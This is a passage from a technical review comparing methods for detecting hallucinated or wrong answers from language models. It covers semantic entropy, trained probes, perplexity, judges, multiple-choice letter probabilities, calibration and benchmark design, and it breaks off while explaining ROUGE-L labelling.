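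The TruthfulQA figures are also much less certain than the TriviaQA ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues had 154 test answers from TruthfulQA and 1,964 from TriviaQA. Their 95% confidence intervals on TruthfulQA are 0.68 to 0.82 for SAPLMA and 0.57 to 0.76 for SelfCheckGPT, while those on TriviaQA are only about ±0.02. All these intervals account for the limited number of test answers, but not for the variation from generating new answers or retraining the probes.

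This benchmark makes weak detectors look better than they are. Li and colleagues used the test set to choose the direction of each score, and none of their AUROC values is below 0.5. A detector that gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones therefore gets credit as if the user had known to reverse its scores. Under such a rule, the 0.42 that Agnimo and colleagues measured for semantic entropy on RAGTruth would become 0.58. Random scores would average about 0.54 on 154 answers, half of them wrong, so EigenScore's 0.55 on TruthfulQA is hardly distinguishable from chance.

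The ranking of untrained detectors depends heavily on the model. On TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 8B but 0.58 with Qwen3 8B, and perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.76. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.72, compared with 0.86 for self-evaluation and 0.87 for SAPLMA. SelfCheckGPT's stronger results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama would have been a poor reason to choose it for the larger model.

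### Access mixed up with supervision

Li and colleagues conclude that more access to the model raises the best performance a detector can reach but doesn't guarantee better detection. The results on Llama 3.2 3B support the second point well. Over all 17 datasets, text-only detectors, those that use token probabilities and those that use hidden states all had an average AUROC of 0.66. Within the hidden-state group, the averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

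The first half is harder to assess because the highest-scoring detectors had labels as well as access to the model. The researchers trained MIND, PRISM and SAPLMA on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20%. For a model like Llama 3.2 3B, the TriviaQA training set has about 5,900 labelled answers, from the same source and labelled the same way as the test answers. SelfCheckGPT, perplexity and self-evaluation used no labels. The benchmark's overview lists MIND as unsupervised, which is true of the original method, but Li and colleagues trained their version on correctness labels.

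One way to separate the two factors is to compare only untrained detectors. On TriviaQA, the best untrained text-only detector averages 0.86, the best with token-probability access averages 0.82, and EigenScore, the only untrained detector with hidden-state access, averages 0.75. This order is the opposite of what the ceiling claim would suggest. The comparison gives no sign that hidden-state access helps a tester who has no labels. It also doesn't show that hidden states contain less information than text, since EigenScore is a single method and the benchmark's version differs from the original.

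Two other hidden-state methods, CCS and HaloScope, are not fully unsupervised because both used the training labels. CCS looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. It used the labels to decide which end of that direction meant "false", while HaloScope used them to choose its settings. HaloScope's scores are also identical to two decimal places for the two smaller Llama models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and several other datasets, which is almost certainly a mistake in the results.

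The ICR Probe, a classifier trained on changes in hidden states and attention from layer to layer, averaged only 0.63 on TriviaQA despite having the same training answers as SAPLMA, so labels alone are not enough either. The benchmark lacks a detector that is trained on these labels but uses only the text of the question and answer. If such a detector matched SAPLMA, most of the probes' advantage would come from supervision, whereas a much lower score would mean that the hidden states contribute more.

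### Tuned combinations and judges

In a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Bouchard and Chauhan tested detectors on commercial models, whose hidden states are inaccessible. They put 1,000 questions from each of six datasets to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two of the datasets were open-ended (NQ-Open and PopQA), two contained maths word problems and two were multiple-choice. For each question, each model wrote one answer to be scored and 15 more at temperature 1 for comparison. Three of the models also acted as judges, rating each answer from 0 to 100.

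Their main proposal is a weighted average of the individual scores. An optimiser chooses the weights that give the highest AUROC on labelled answers. To avoid testing on the answers used to tune the weights, the researchers split each dataset into five parts, tuned the weights on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been tested on.

The tuned average beat all of its components in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. It did so in seven of the eight combinations with open-ended questions. The table gives the best AUROC in each of these cases.

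| Model that answered | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The exception is GPT-3.5 on PopQA, where the similarity between answers' embeddings did best. The tuned average had some advantage in these comparisons because it learned from about 800 labelled answers, while its components used none. The results also support the point about supervision. The researchers had no token probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the tuned average used only text, yet it came first on five of the six datasets. A tester can therefore gain something from labels without extra access to the model.

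No single score was best in all 24 cases. Excluding the tuned average, detectors that compare repeated answers came first in 11 cases, judges in 8 and token probabilities in 5, although token probabilities were available in only 18. Bouchard and Chauhan state that the judges were consistently weaker than the other two kinds, but these counts are more mixed. The judges did poorly in an earlier version of the experiment, which used only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On PopQA answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the best judge had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the best detector that compares repeated answers. The later version added GPT-4o, which was the best of the three judges in 19 of the 24 cases.

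Models that were better at answering a dataset's questions tended to be better at judging answers to them. The GPT-3.5 judge was close to chance on GSM8K's maths problems, whichever model had written the answers. If the best judge is also the best at answering, an operator might have it answer the questions instead. Using it only as a judge might be cheaper, though, since reading an answer and writing one number takes few tokens.

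A detector with a respectable AUROC is not always a useful filter. For GPT-3.5 on PopQA, the best detector by F1 accepted 79% of the right answers, but only 32% of the answers it accepted were right. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 15% of the PopQA questions correctly, and the best method that compares repeated answers raised its accuracy to 69% when the system withheld every answer with a confidence below 0.6. However, the system can have answered at most 22% of the questions at that accuracy, because only 15% of the original answers were right.

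### Measuring similarity by degree

*OpenHalDet*, the UQLM experiments and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) all suggest that it matters how a detector compares repeated answers. The last of these tested 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (programming problems). The models answered with and without written reasoning. Two methods, Deg and EigV, did best overall across seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage.

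Deg and EigV both start from a table of how similar each answer is to every other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deg is one minus the average of the whole table, including each answer's similarity to itself. Suppose four of five answers are the same and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The 25 entries add up to 18.6, so Deg is 0.26. If the fifth answer's similarity to the others were 0.4, Deg would fall to 0.19. Discrete semantic entropy would be 0.50 in both cases, provided the fifth answer stayed in its own group. EigV is roughly a count of distinct meanings, but it can be fractional. It equals 2 when the answers form two groups with nothing in common, and falls towards 1 as the groups become more alike.

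The good results for Deg and EigV agree with those of Pawar and colleagues, whose ungrouped similarity score detected errors that semantic entropy missed. But Ou and colleagues based their overall ranking on three tasks and seven measures, and found that a method's effectiveness depends on the task and on how the model generates its answers. Ranking first overall is therefore only moderate evidence that a method works well on open-ended factual questions. They also found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores, so a threshold chosen for a small model would probably flag too few answers from a larger one.

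LM-Polygraph, an older software framework for comparing detectors, is harder to compare with these studies. According to Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, the framework concentrates on short answers and evaluates detectors by the prediction-rejection ratio, without testing calibration. A useless detector gets 0 on that ratio but 0.5 on AUROC, so the two scores are not comparable.

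Müller and colleagues designed a benchmark to cover what LM-Polygraph leaves out. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from up to 20 open models. Three of their seven datasets ask for a number and four are multiple-choice. They compared stated confidence, P(True), answer consistency (the share of ten attempts that reach the same conclusion), and a score that adjusts token probabilities for meaning. Only answer consistency was well calibrated.

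For the questions with numeric answers, a second prompt extracts the final number from each attempt, and the detector compares these numbers instead of the long solutions. This can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues applied semantic entropy to Llama 3.1 8B's full answers on GSM8K, they got an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance.

The result for answer consistency seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that models that reason step by step were often underconfident or overconfident. The choice of measure may explain part of this, because one of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers. If accuracy were exactly half the stated confidence in every bin, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model would be badly overconfident.

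### Why semantic entropy's scores differ

Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the *Nature* study, but only 0.63 and 0.59 in the first table above. The next table compares results from several studies.

| Study | Questions | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Five datasets, without passages | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral | 0.79 |
| *Small Updates, Big Doubts* | TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.82–0.83 |
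| Li and colleagues | TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 |
| Li and colleagues | TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B | 0.71–0.72 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | PreciseWikiQA | Llama 2, Mistral | 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues | TruthfulQA | All four main models | 0.54–0.60 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | – | 0.58 |
| Pawar and colleagues | Seven datasets | GPT-5.4 | 0.48–0.62 |

When the model and the questions are the same, the studies largely agree. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, two studies' scores differ by 0.03 to 0.04, and the TruthfulQA results are also close. Changing the model on TriviaQA moves the score by up to 0.08, while switching from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA lowers it by 0.11 to 0.25, depending on the model. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter more than the details of the procedure.

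Much of the gap between the two averages arises because Farquhar and colleagues removed the passages from their questions, while Li and colleagues kept them. On the SQuAD questions with passages, semantic entropy scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the four main models. Hajji and colleagues found that semantic entropy tends to fail on errors where the answer departs from a supplied text.

The procedures also differ in ways that probably matter. Five samples, instead of ten, can be divided into groups by size in only seven ways, so the discrete version would give many questions the same score. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence and used GPT-3.5 to compare meanings. Li and colleagues used a smaller NLI model. Their general prompt for open-ended questions does not ask for brevity, and longer answers are harder to group.

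Weighting the samples by probability can also make complete disagreement look like near certainty. Li and colleagues weight each sample by the likelihood of its whole sequence and mention no correction for length. Suppose a model gives five different answers, one with 2 tokens and four with 12, and the average log-probability per token is −0.5 in each. The short answer gets 97% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.16. With length normalisation, all five would count equally and the entropy would be 1.61, the maximum for five samples.

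Poor samples cannot be the whole explanation, because SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and the same type of NLI model. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.92, while semantic entropy scored 0.71. One important difference is that SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the answer under test, while semantic entropy scores only the samples. On this model, all five detectors that score only the samples got 0.71 to 0.76, and all five untrained detectors that score the answer itself got 0.83 to 0.92. The pattern is much weaker on the other models, so it may partly reflect how often this model's main answer differed from its samples.

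Bouchard and Chauhan had better results with the discrete version of semantic entropy, calculated from 16 answers. This measure and the average probability of no contradiction, which also relies on an NLI model, were the best text comparisons in 18 of their 24 cases. They also tested 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 comparison answers, and in 21 cases AUROC generally rose with each step, but by less each time. Using only five samples may therefore put all such detectors at a disadvantage, though this does not explain why semantic entropy did worse than others using the same five.

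Results for other detectors also vary between studies, sometimes because the same name covers different procedures. The basic P(True) was no better than chance on PreciseWikiQA in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, whereas self-evaluation scored between 0.76 and 0.88 on TriviaQA in *OpenHalDet*. The models in *OpenHalDet* are newer and could write an assessment before giving a verdict. For Qwen3 8B, length-normalised entropy and perplexity have identical scores on seven of the eight question-answering sets. The benchmark's program uses the token probabilities of the single answer when those of the samples are missing, which probably explains the identical scores.

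### Accuracy against cost

Li and colleagues measured how long each detector took to process up to 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B on one graphics processor. The times below are averages over four datasets, covering science questions, conversations about a passage, maths and programming. The AUROC column repeats the TriviaQA averages for the four main models, so those scores come from different questions than the times do.

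| Detector | Seconds per 100 answers | Extra model replies per answer | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | None | 0.82 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | None | 0.87 |
| Stated confidence | 11 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Self-evaluation | 174 | 1 | 0.82 |
| EigenScore | 434 | 5 | 0.75 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 441 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 444 | 5 | 0.73 |

The last three detectors spend nearly all of their time generating the five extra answers. SelfCheckGPT takes about 100 times as long as perplexity and improves AUROC by 0.04. Semantic entropy takes just as long as SelfCheckGPT and does worse than perplexity. The gap in seconds would be smaller on TriviaQA, because trivia answers are usually shorter than solutions to maths problems, but a detector that needs five extra answers would still multiply generation time by about six.

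Self-evaluation is slow here because the model writes 68 tokens on average before the program gets a verdict. The original P(True) reads the probability of a single token and would be much faster, though it might be less accurate.

Some of the benchmark's other timings are not comparable. The benchmark lists SAR, which weights the uncertainty of the samples by their similarity, at 5 seconds. SAR needs the same five extra answers, so this figure seems to leave out the sampling time. MIND's 84 seconds is about a fifth of the sampling time and probably includes generating the main answer once, which the figures for SAPLMA and perplexity do not.

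SAPLMA appears to offer the best value in the table, but its 4.6 seconds exclude labeling. The TriviaQA labels required reference answers and about 5,900 paid judgments by GPT-4o-mini. An operator who answers millions of similar questions could easily recover that expense. For a service with few questions or topics that keep changing, the labels could cost more than repeated sampling, and perplexity would be a sensible starting point if token probabilities are available.

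With all of its components, the tuned average that Bouchard and Chauhan propose needs labelled answers for tuning, then 15 extra answers and three judgments for every question. An operator could reduce this by dropping components that get little weight, and the diminishing returns from sampling suggest that fewer than 15 answers would often be enough. When answers involve long reasoning, sampling takes a lot of computation whichever detector uses it. The reasoning models that Müller and colleagues tested averaged 4,086 tokens per answer on SciBench, a set of university science problems, so one consistency score based on ten attempts takes about 41,000 tokens.

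## Tests on multiple-choice questions

With multiple-choice questions, the tester can compare letters instead of grouping answers by meaning or judging whether they match the reference. A letter is normally a single token, so one probability can cover the whole answer. These advantages depend on the model replying with a letter straight away, and a model can also pick the right option by guessing.

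### The probability of a letter

The tester lists the options, ends the prompt with a word such as "Answer:", and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Other tokens usually get some probability too, so testers often rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1:

$$q_k=\frac{p(k\mid x)}{\sum_{j\in\{A,B,C,D\}}p(j\mid x)}$$

The model's confidence is the probability q of the letter it chose, and the hallucination score is one minus q. Suppose B has a probability of 0.55, C has 0.30, A has 0.10 and D has 0.05. The answer B gets a score of 0.45. The entropy over the four letters is 1.07 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39. Since each letter has a different meaning, this is also the exact semantic entropy, and computing it takes only one pass through the model.

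A tester who sees only the model's text can ask the question repeatedly and count how often the model picks each letter. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities may approximate these frequencies well when the answer is a single token, but not when it is an explanation. At the time, ChatGPT's interface returned probabilities for at most five tokens per position, which can cover four options but not the ten in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU.

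Counting sampled answers gives only a rough estimate of the letter probabilities when there are few samples. With five samples, the estimated probability of B has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 5), or 0.22, and reducing that to 0.05 would take 99 samples. All five samples agree on B about 5% of the time, which gives a question with an entropy of 1.07 a measured entropy of 0. Samples are even less informative among confident answers. Five samples agree 77% of the time when the top letter has a probability of 0.95, and 99.5% of the time when it has a probability of 0.999. Most of these answers therefore get tied scores, whereas the probabilities themselves would rank them.

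### When the reply does not begin with the answer

Sampled letters estimate the letter probabilities only if the model answers directly. If it reasons first, the chance of ending on letter k is an average over every chain of reasoning r that it might write:

$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,r)$$

Suppose a model arrives at B in half of its attempts at a question and at C in the other half, and each time it then writes that letter with a probability of 0.99. The letter's probability in a single reply therefore suggests 99% confidence in an answer that the model gives half the time. Counting the final letters of many complete replies gives the correct 50%.

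Two studies found this kind of overconfidence. According to *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), models were more confident in their chosen option when they reasoned before answering, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration worsened for most of the models. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images by having a model reason and answer several times in one conversation. After a single round, the model gave its answer a probability close to 1, although its accuracy had not improved. Reasoning that mentioned the answer more often also tended to produce higher confidence in it, even when the answer was wrong.

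The probability of a reasoned reply's first token is no better as a measure of confidence, because that token is usually a word like "Let" or "First". In an experiment that did not use multiple-choice questions, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and checked how often the reply was correct. For one base model, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the twentieth. The newer Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, but its replies were about as accurate when they began with any of the others.

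A model may also open with ordinary words when nobody asked it to reason. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this misleads a tester. In the first, the reply begins "I believe the answer is A", so the first token is not an option letter. In the second, the reply is "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like option A but is only an article. The paper's remedy, output prefilling, is to write the opening words of the reply for the model so that the next token has to be its choice.

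The same mismatch can ruin the correctness labels. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Their program marked a reply as right if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. Average accuracy was 80% with ordinary prompts but 14%, worse than guessing, when they asked the models to reason step by step. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is X" raised measured accuracy to 76%, and making the models finish each reply with a single letter raised it to 81%. A detector tested against the first set of labels would have scored well mainly by recognising which replies ended in a bare letter.

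Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared the raw probability of an answer letter with its probability after rescaling, which makes the letters' probabilities sum to 1. If B has 0.30, the other letters share 0.20 and the rest goes to words such as "The", the raw confidence is 0.30 and the rescaled confidence is 0.60. Papers report calibration error for both under the same name. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, covering both classification tasks and exam questions, the choice changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. Part of that change came from identifying the model's answer by one rule and marking it by another. With a single rule, the average change was 0.114, which is still larger than many differences between models.

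### Spaces, letters and positions

When a prompt ends in "Answer:", the tester can add a space to the prompt and look up the probability of the token "D", or leave the space out and look up the token for a space followed by "D". These are separate tokens, and language models assign them different probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on MMLU with 15 open models and found that the token with the space gave higher accuracy in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.005. For Gemma 3 4B, calibration error fell from 0.074 to 0.017. Switching conventions also reversed the order of the two best models, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B. The largest effect on accuracy was over 11%, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions.

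The study did not report AUROC, so it is hard to say how much the space matters for detecting errors. The right choice may also differ between models. With the recommended token, calibration got slightly worse for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, from 0.039 to 0.049.

*Mind the Gap* cites earlier work which found that models favour certain letters and certain positions in the list. Average accuracy can hide this, because a model that prefers A gains points wherever A is right and loses them elsewhere. When the options were shuffled, Llama 3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 63.4%, almost the same as with the original order, but many of its individual answers may still have changed. Listing the options before the question cut accuracy to 48%.

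A preference for one letter matters most on questions that the model cannot answer. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.40 and the other three letters 0.20 each. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, the model will always choose A with 40% confidence and be right 25% of the time. Drawing more samples will give the same 40%, because the order of the options stays the same. A tester can remove the bias by asking four times and moving every option along one place each time, so that each option occupies each position once. The average probability of each option is then 0.25, the right confidence for a guess. This takes four short passes, fewer than most detectors that compare repeated answers need.

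### Lists with no right option

Letter probabilities measure each option relative to the others, so an option can score highly just by being the least bad. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested this by deleting every correct choice, which made every answer wrong. On MetaTool (choosing a software tool for a task) and ECtHR (cases from the European Court of Human Rights), the models' average confidence in their answers still lay between 0.74 and 0.87, depending on the model. HotpotQA produced lower averages, from 0.49 up to 0.71. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted a typical wrong answer from MetaTool or ECtHR.

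Adding "none of the above" helps when the wrong options are easy to dismiss. When the researchers filled the list with random choices from elsewhere in the dataset, the models selected "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. With the original wrong options, they did so 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA and only 7% to 37% on the court cases. The models therefore chose it least often when the alternatives were plausible and the field was specialised, which is when a user would most need it.

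Training models on questions where "none of the above" is correct helps only partly. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), fine-tuning raised accuracy on these questions to 57.7%, still well below the models' accuracy on standard questions. Most benchmarks always include a right answer, which makes the letter probabilities look more reliable than they would be for a user who writes the options without knowing the answer.

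### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. It will get about 10 of the guesses right and score 70%. Now give it a perfect detector of ignorance, which assigns a score of 1 to every guess and 0 to every answer that the model knows. All 30 wrong answers get a 1. Of the 70 right answers, 60 get a 0 and 10 get a 1, so the wrong answer ranks higher in six sevenths of the pairs and ties in the rest. The AUROC is

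$$\frac{60}{70}\times 1+\frac{10}{70}\times\frac12=0.93$$

No detector can beat this score without information about the right answer, because the 10 correct guesses differ from the 30 wrong ones only by luck. The maximum score depends on the share of right answers that are guesses. If the model knew only 20 of the answers, half of its right answers would be guesses and the maximum would be 0.75. With 60 known answers, the maximum would be 0.97 for questions with ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, and 0.88 for true-or-false questions.

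For an imperfect detector, let a be the AUROC for telling guesses from known answers, and g the share of right answers that are guesses. The measured AUROC is then (1 − g)a + g/2. Lucky guesses move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 and lower it most for good detectors, so the differences between detectors shrink. Real models also have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and a good detector should give such answers an intermediate score.

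Whether a lucky guess should count against the detector depends on the purpose of the test. The guessed answer is true, so by the usual definition it is not a hallucination, and a user who only wants to avoid false answers loses a correct one if the system withholds it. A researcher who wants to know whether the detector flags guesses should treat the 0.93 as a perfect result.

### What the detector benchmarks found

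The *OpenHalDet* benchmark includes three multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Belebele, a reading comprehension set in many languages. Li and colleagues told the models to reply with only the option letter. They had GPT-4o-mini label the answers, although comparing the letters with the answer key would have been enough. The table shows AUROC values from the benchmark's appendix, averaged over the four main models.

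| Detector | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| MIND | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PRISM | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

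Perplexity came within 0.04 of the best probe on all three sets, with no labelled answers and no extra model runs. When the reply is one letter, perplexity is close to one divided by that letter's probability, and no filler words dilute it. The result was similar for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on ARC-Challenge, where perplexity scored 0.81 and PRISM, the best probe, scored 0.82. Hidden states and thousands of labels added little on these tests for a tester who already had token probabilities.

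A smaller experiment had a different result. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scored 1,999 question-and-answer pairs from ARC-Challenge with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A score based on hidden states, set up with 50 examples, had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for log-probability. Both figures are modest and come from one very small model, so they are weak evidence that larger models would show the same advantage.

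Semantic entropy performed poorly even though fixed options remove the difficulty of grouping answers, probably because the models were confident. On ARC-Challenge, its AUROC was 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, but only 0.50 for Qwen3 14B. For Qwen3 8B, semantic entropy and lexical similarity had the same AUROC, 0.52. We would expect this if the five sampled letters nearly always agreed, since both detectors would then give almost every question the same score.

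The sampling settings made agreement even more likely. Li and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but with a "top-p" of 0.9, which restricts the choice at each step to the smallest set of likely tokens with a total probability of at least 0.9. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, this would rule out the last letter. If one letter has a probability above 0.9, the software can never pick another, whereas perplexity can still rank an answer with a probability of 0.91 below one with 0.999. The results for semantic entropy are therefore weak evidence of how the exact entropy of the letters would have performed.

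Detector performance also varied from model to model. Self-evaluation on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.53 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.76 for Qwen3 8B, where it beat all the probes. Scores close to 0.5 are especially suspect because Li and colleagues used the test answers to choose the direction of each score.

The *UQLM* experiments also used ARC and CommonsenseQA. In the version run on Gemini 1.0 Pro, Bouchard and Chauhan chose the threshold for each detector that gave the highest F1 on the answers set aside for tuning, with right answers as the positive class.

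| Best detector of each kind | ARC: precision / recall / F1 | CommonsenseQA: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares 16 answers | 0.92 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.97 / 0.81 |
| Token probabilities | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.73 / 0.87 / 0.80 |
| Judge | 0.93 / 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.76 / 0.75 |
| Tuned average | 0.91 / 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.94 / 0.80 |

An F1 of 0.95 mostly reflects easy questions rather than excellent detection. A detector that accepts every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the model's accuracy, so its F1 is 0.95 if the model gets 90% of the questions right and 0.81 if it gets 68% right. The best thresholds in the table accept nearly all the right answers, and on CommonsenseQA about three in ten accepted answers were wrong. The judge had the lowest F1, but it was slightly more precise than the detectors that compare answers because it rejected more.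 The ranking might have been different if wrong answers had been the positive class.

On both multiple-choice sets, the best score based on token probabilities was the lowest token probability in the answer. For a one-letter answer, this is the letter's probability, so the result agrees with the finding for perplexity in *OpenHalDet*.

### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that the probabilities Anthropic's models gave to lettered options were well calibrated. A theory that Nakkiran and colleagues proposed later may explain this result. It holds that a base model must be able to predict its own reply to be well calibrated. A model that answers a lettered question directly meets this condition automatically, because its probabilities for the first token are its probabilities for the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues treat multiple choice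 as a special case and did not test it themselves.

That reasoning covers base models, while most people use models with further training. *Mind the Gap* tested four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU. These are the results with the recommended token:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 68.7% | 0.005 | 0.038 |
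| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 82.6% | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 0.017 | 0.204 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3% | 60.1% | 0.005 | 0.120 |

Tuning made calibration worse in all four cases, but by very different amounts. The Llama models became more accurate and stayed reasonably calibrated. Gemma and Mistral gained no accuracy, and their confidence was off by 20 and 12 percentage points on average. Asking the base Llama 3.1 8B model to reason before choosing also made calibration worse, raising its calibration error from 0.005 to 0.038, while its accuracy rose from 63.9% to 70.1%.

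Calibration was worse on harder questions in Karmakar and Chatterjee's 2026 tests. The five tuned models answered between 16% and 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The calibration error of their letter probabilities ranged from 0.085 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.497 for Gemma 3 4B. Stated confidence had a larger error for every model, between 0.61 and 0.78, and its average was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not remove this gap. On the easier datasets, neither letter probabilities nor stated confidence was consistently better calibrated.

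Models also don't always give a number when asked to state their confidence. With one wording of the question, Mistral 7B almost never gave a usable number on three of the five datasets, while with other wordings it did most of the time. Testers usually drop the unusable replies, so the calibration figure may describe only a small part of the answers.

An operator with labelled answers can rescale the letter probabilities, but the rescaling has to be fitted to questions like those the model will answer. Rescaling fitted to MMLU would probably leave Gemma 3 4B badly overconfident on MMLU-Pro.

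### From options to free answers

A detector that works on multiple-choice questions may fail on free-form answers, and vice versa. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested the same detectors on TriviaQA and MMLU. For all three models, semantic entropy and a semantic entropy probe had much lower AUROCs on MMLU, the multiple-choice set, than on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, MMLU | Probe, TriviaQA | Probe, MMLU |
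|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this drop. *Mind the Gap* reports that Qwen3 8B scores about 75% on MMLU, which is what a model would score if it knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. One in nine of its right answers would then be a guess. By the formula above, this would lower a detector's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78, not to 0.64. The rest of the drop must come from the subject matter, the way the options change the model's behaviour, or ties between samples. The comparison cannot separate these causes because the two datasets ask different questions.

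The ranking of the detectors also changes. In *OpenHalDet*, SelfCheckGPT scored higher than perplexity on TriviaQA (0.86 vs. 0.82) but lower on ARC-Challenge (0.62 vs. 0.72). A tester who saw only the ARC-Challenge results would have picked perplexity, the weaker detector on TriviaQA.

A good multiple-choice score shows that the model's probabilities separate the questions it can answer from those it cannot, as long as someone supplies the candidate answers. To use this ability on a free-form answer, the tester has to turn the answer into a question with fixed options, as P(True) does. The calibration may still not carry over, since the basic P(True) was poorly calibrated on models that did well with lettered options.

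The options also give the model information. One MMLU question asks for the most common natural form of silicon and offers metallic element, sulfide, fluoride and oxide. A model can choose oxide by ruling out the other three, even if it couldn't name the compound without the options. Ruling them out may also make the model confident, in which case the probability it assigns to the letter doesn't indicate whether it would get the same question wrong without options.

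A fairer test of transfer would be to ask the same model the same questions with and without options and compare the detectors on both. This works for "What is the capital of France?" but less well for many exam questions. Without options, reasonable answers to the silicon question include "silica", "quartz", "sand" and "silicate minerals", and the tester must again decide which of these mean the same thing and which to mark as correct.

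## How the correctness label changes the result

Older studies marked open-ended answers right or wrong by counting the words they shared with the reference, while most newer ones use an LLM judge. Switching between these methods can change a detector's AUROC by more than 0.2, even though the answers and the detector's scores stay the same.

### Counting shared words

The usual word-count rule is ROUGE-L, the same score that the lexical similarity detector uses, but here the program compares the model's answer with the reference. If the answer has n words, the reference has r, and their longest shared series has L, then the common "F1" version of the score is

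$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{n+r}$$

The tester marks the answer right if this score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

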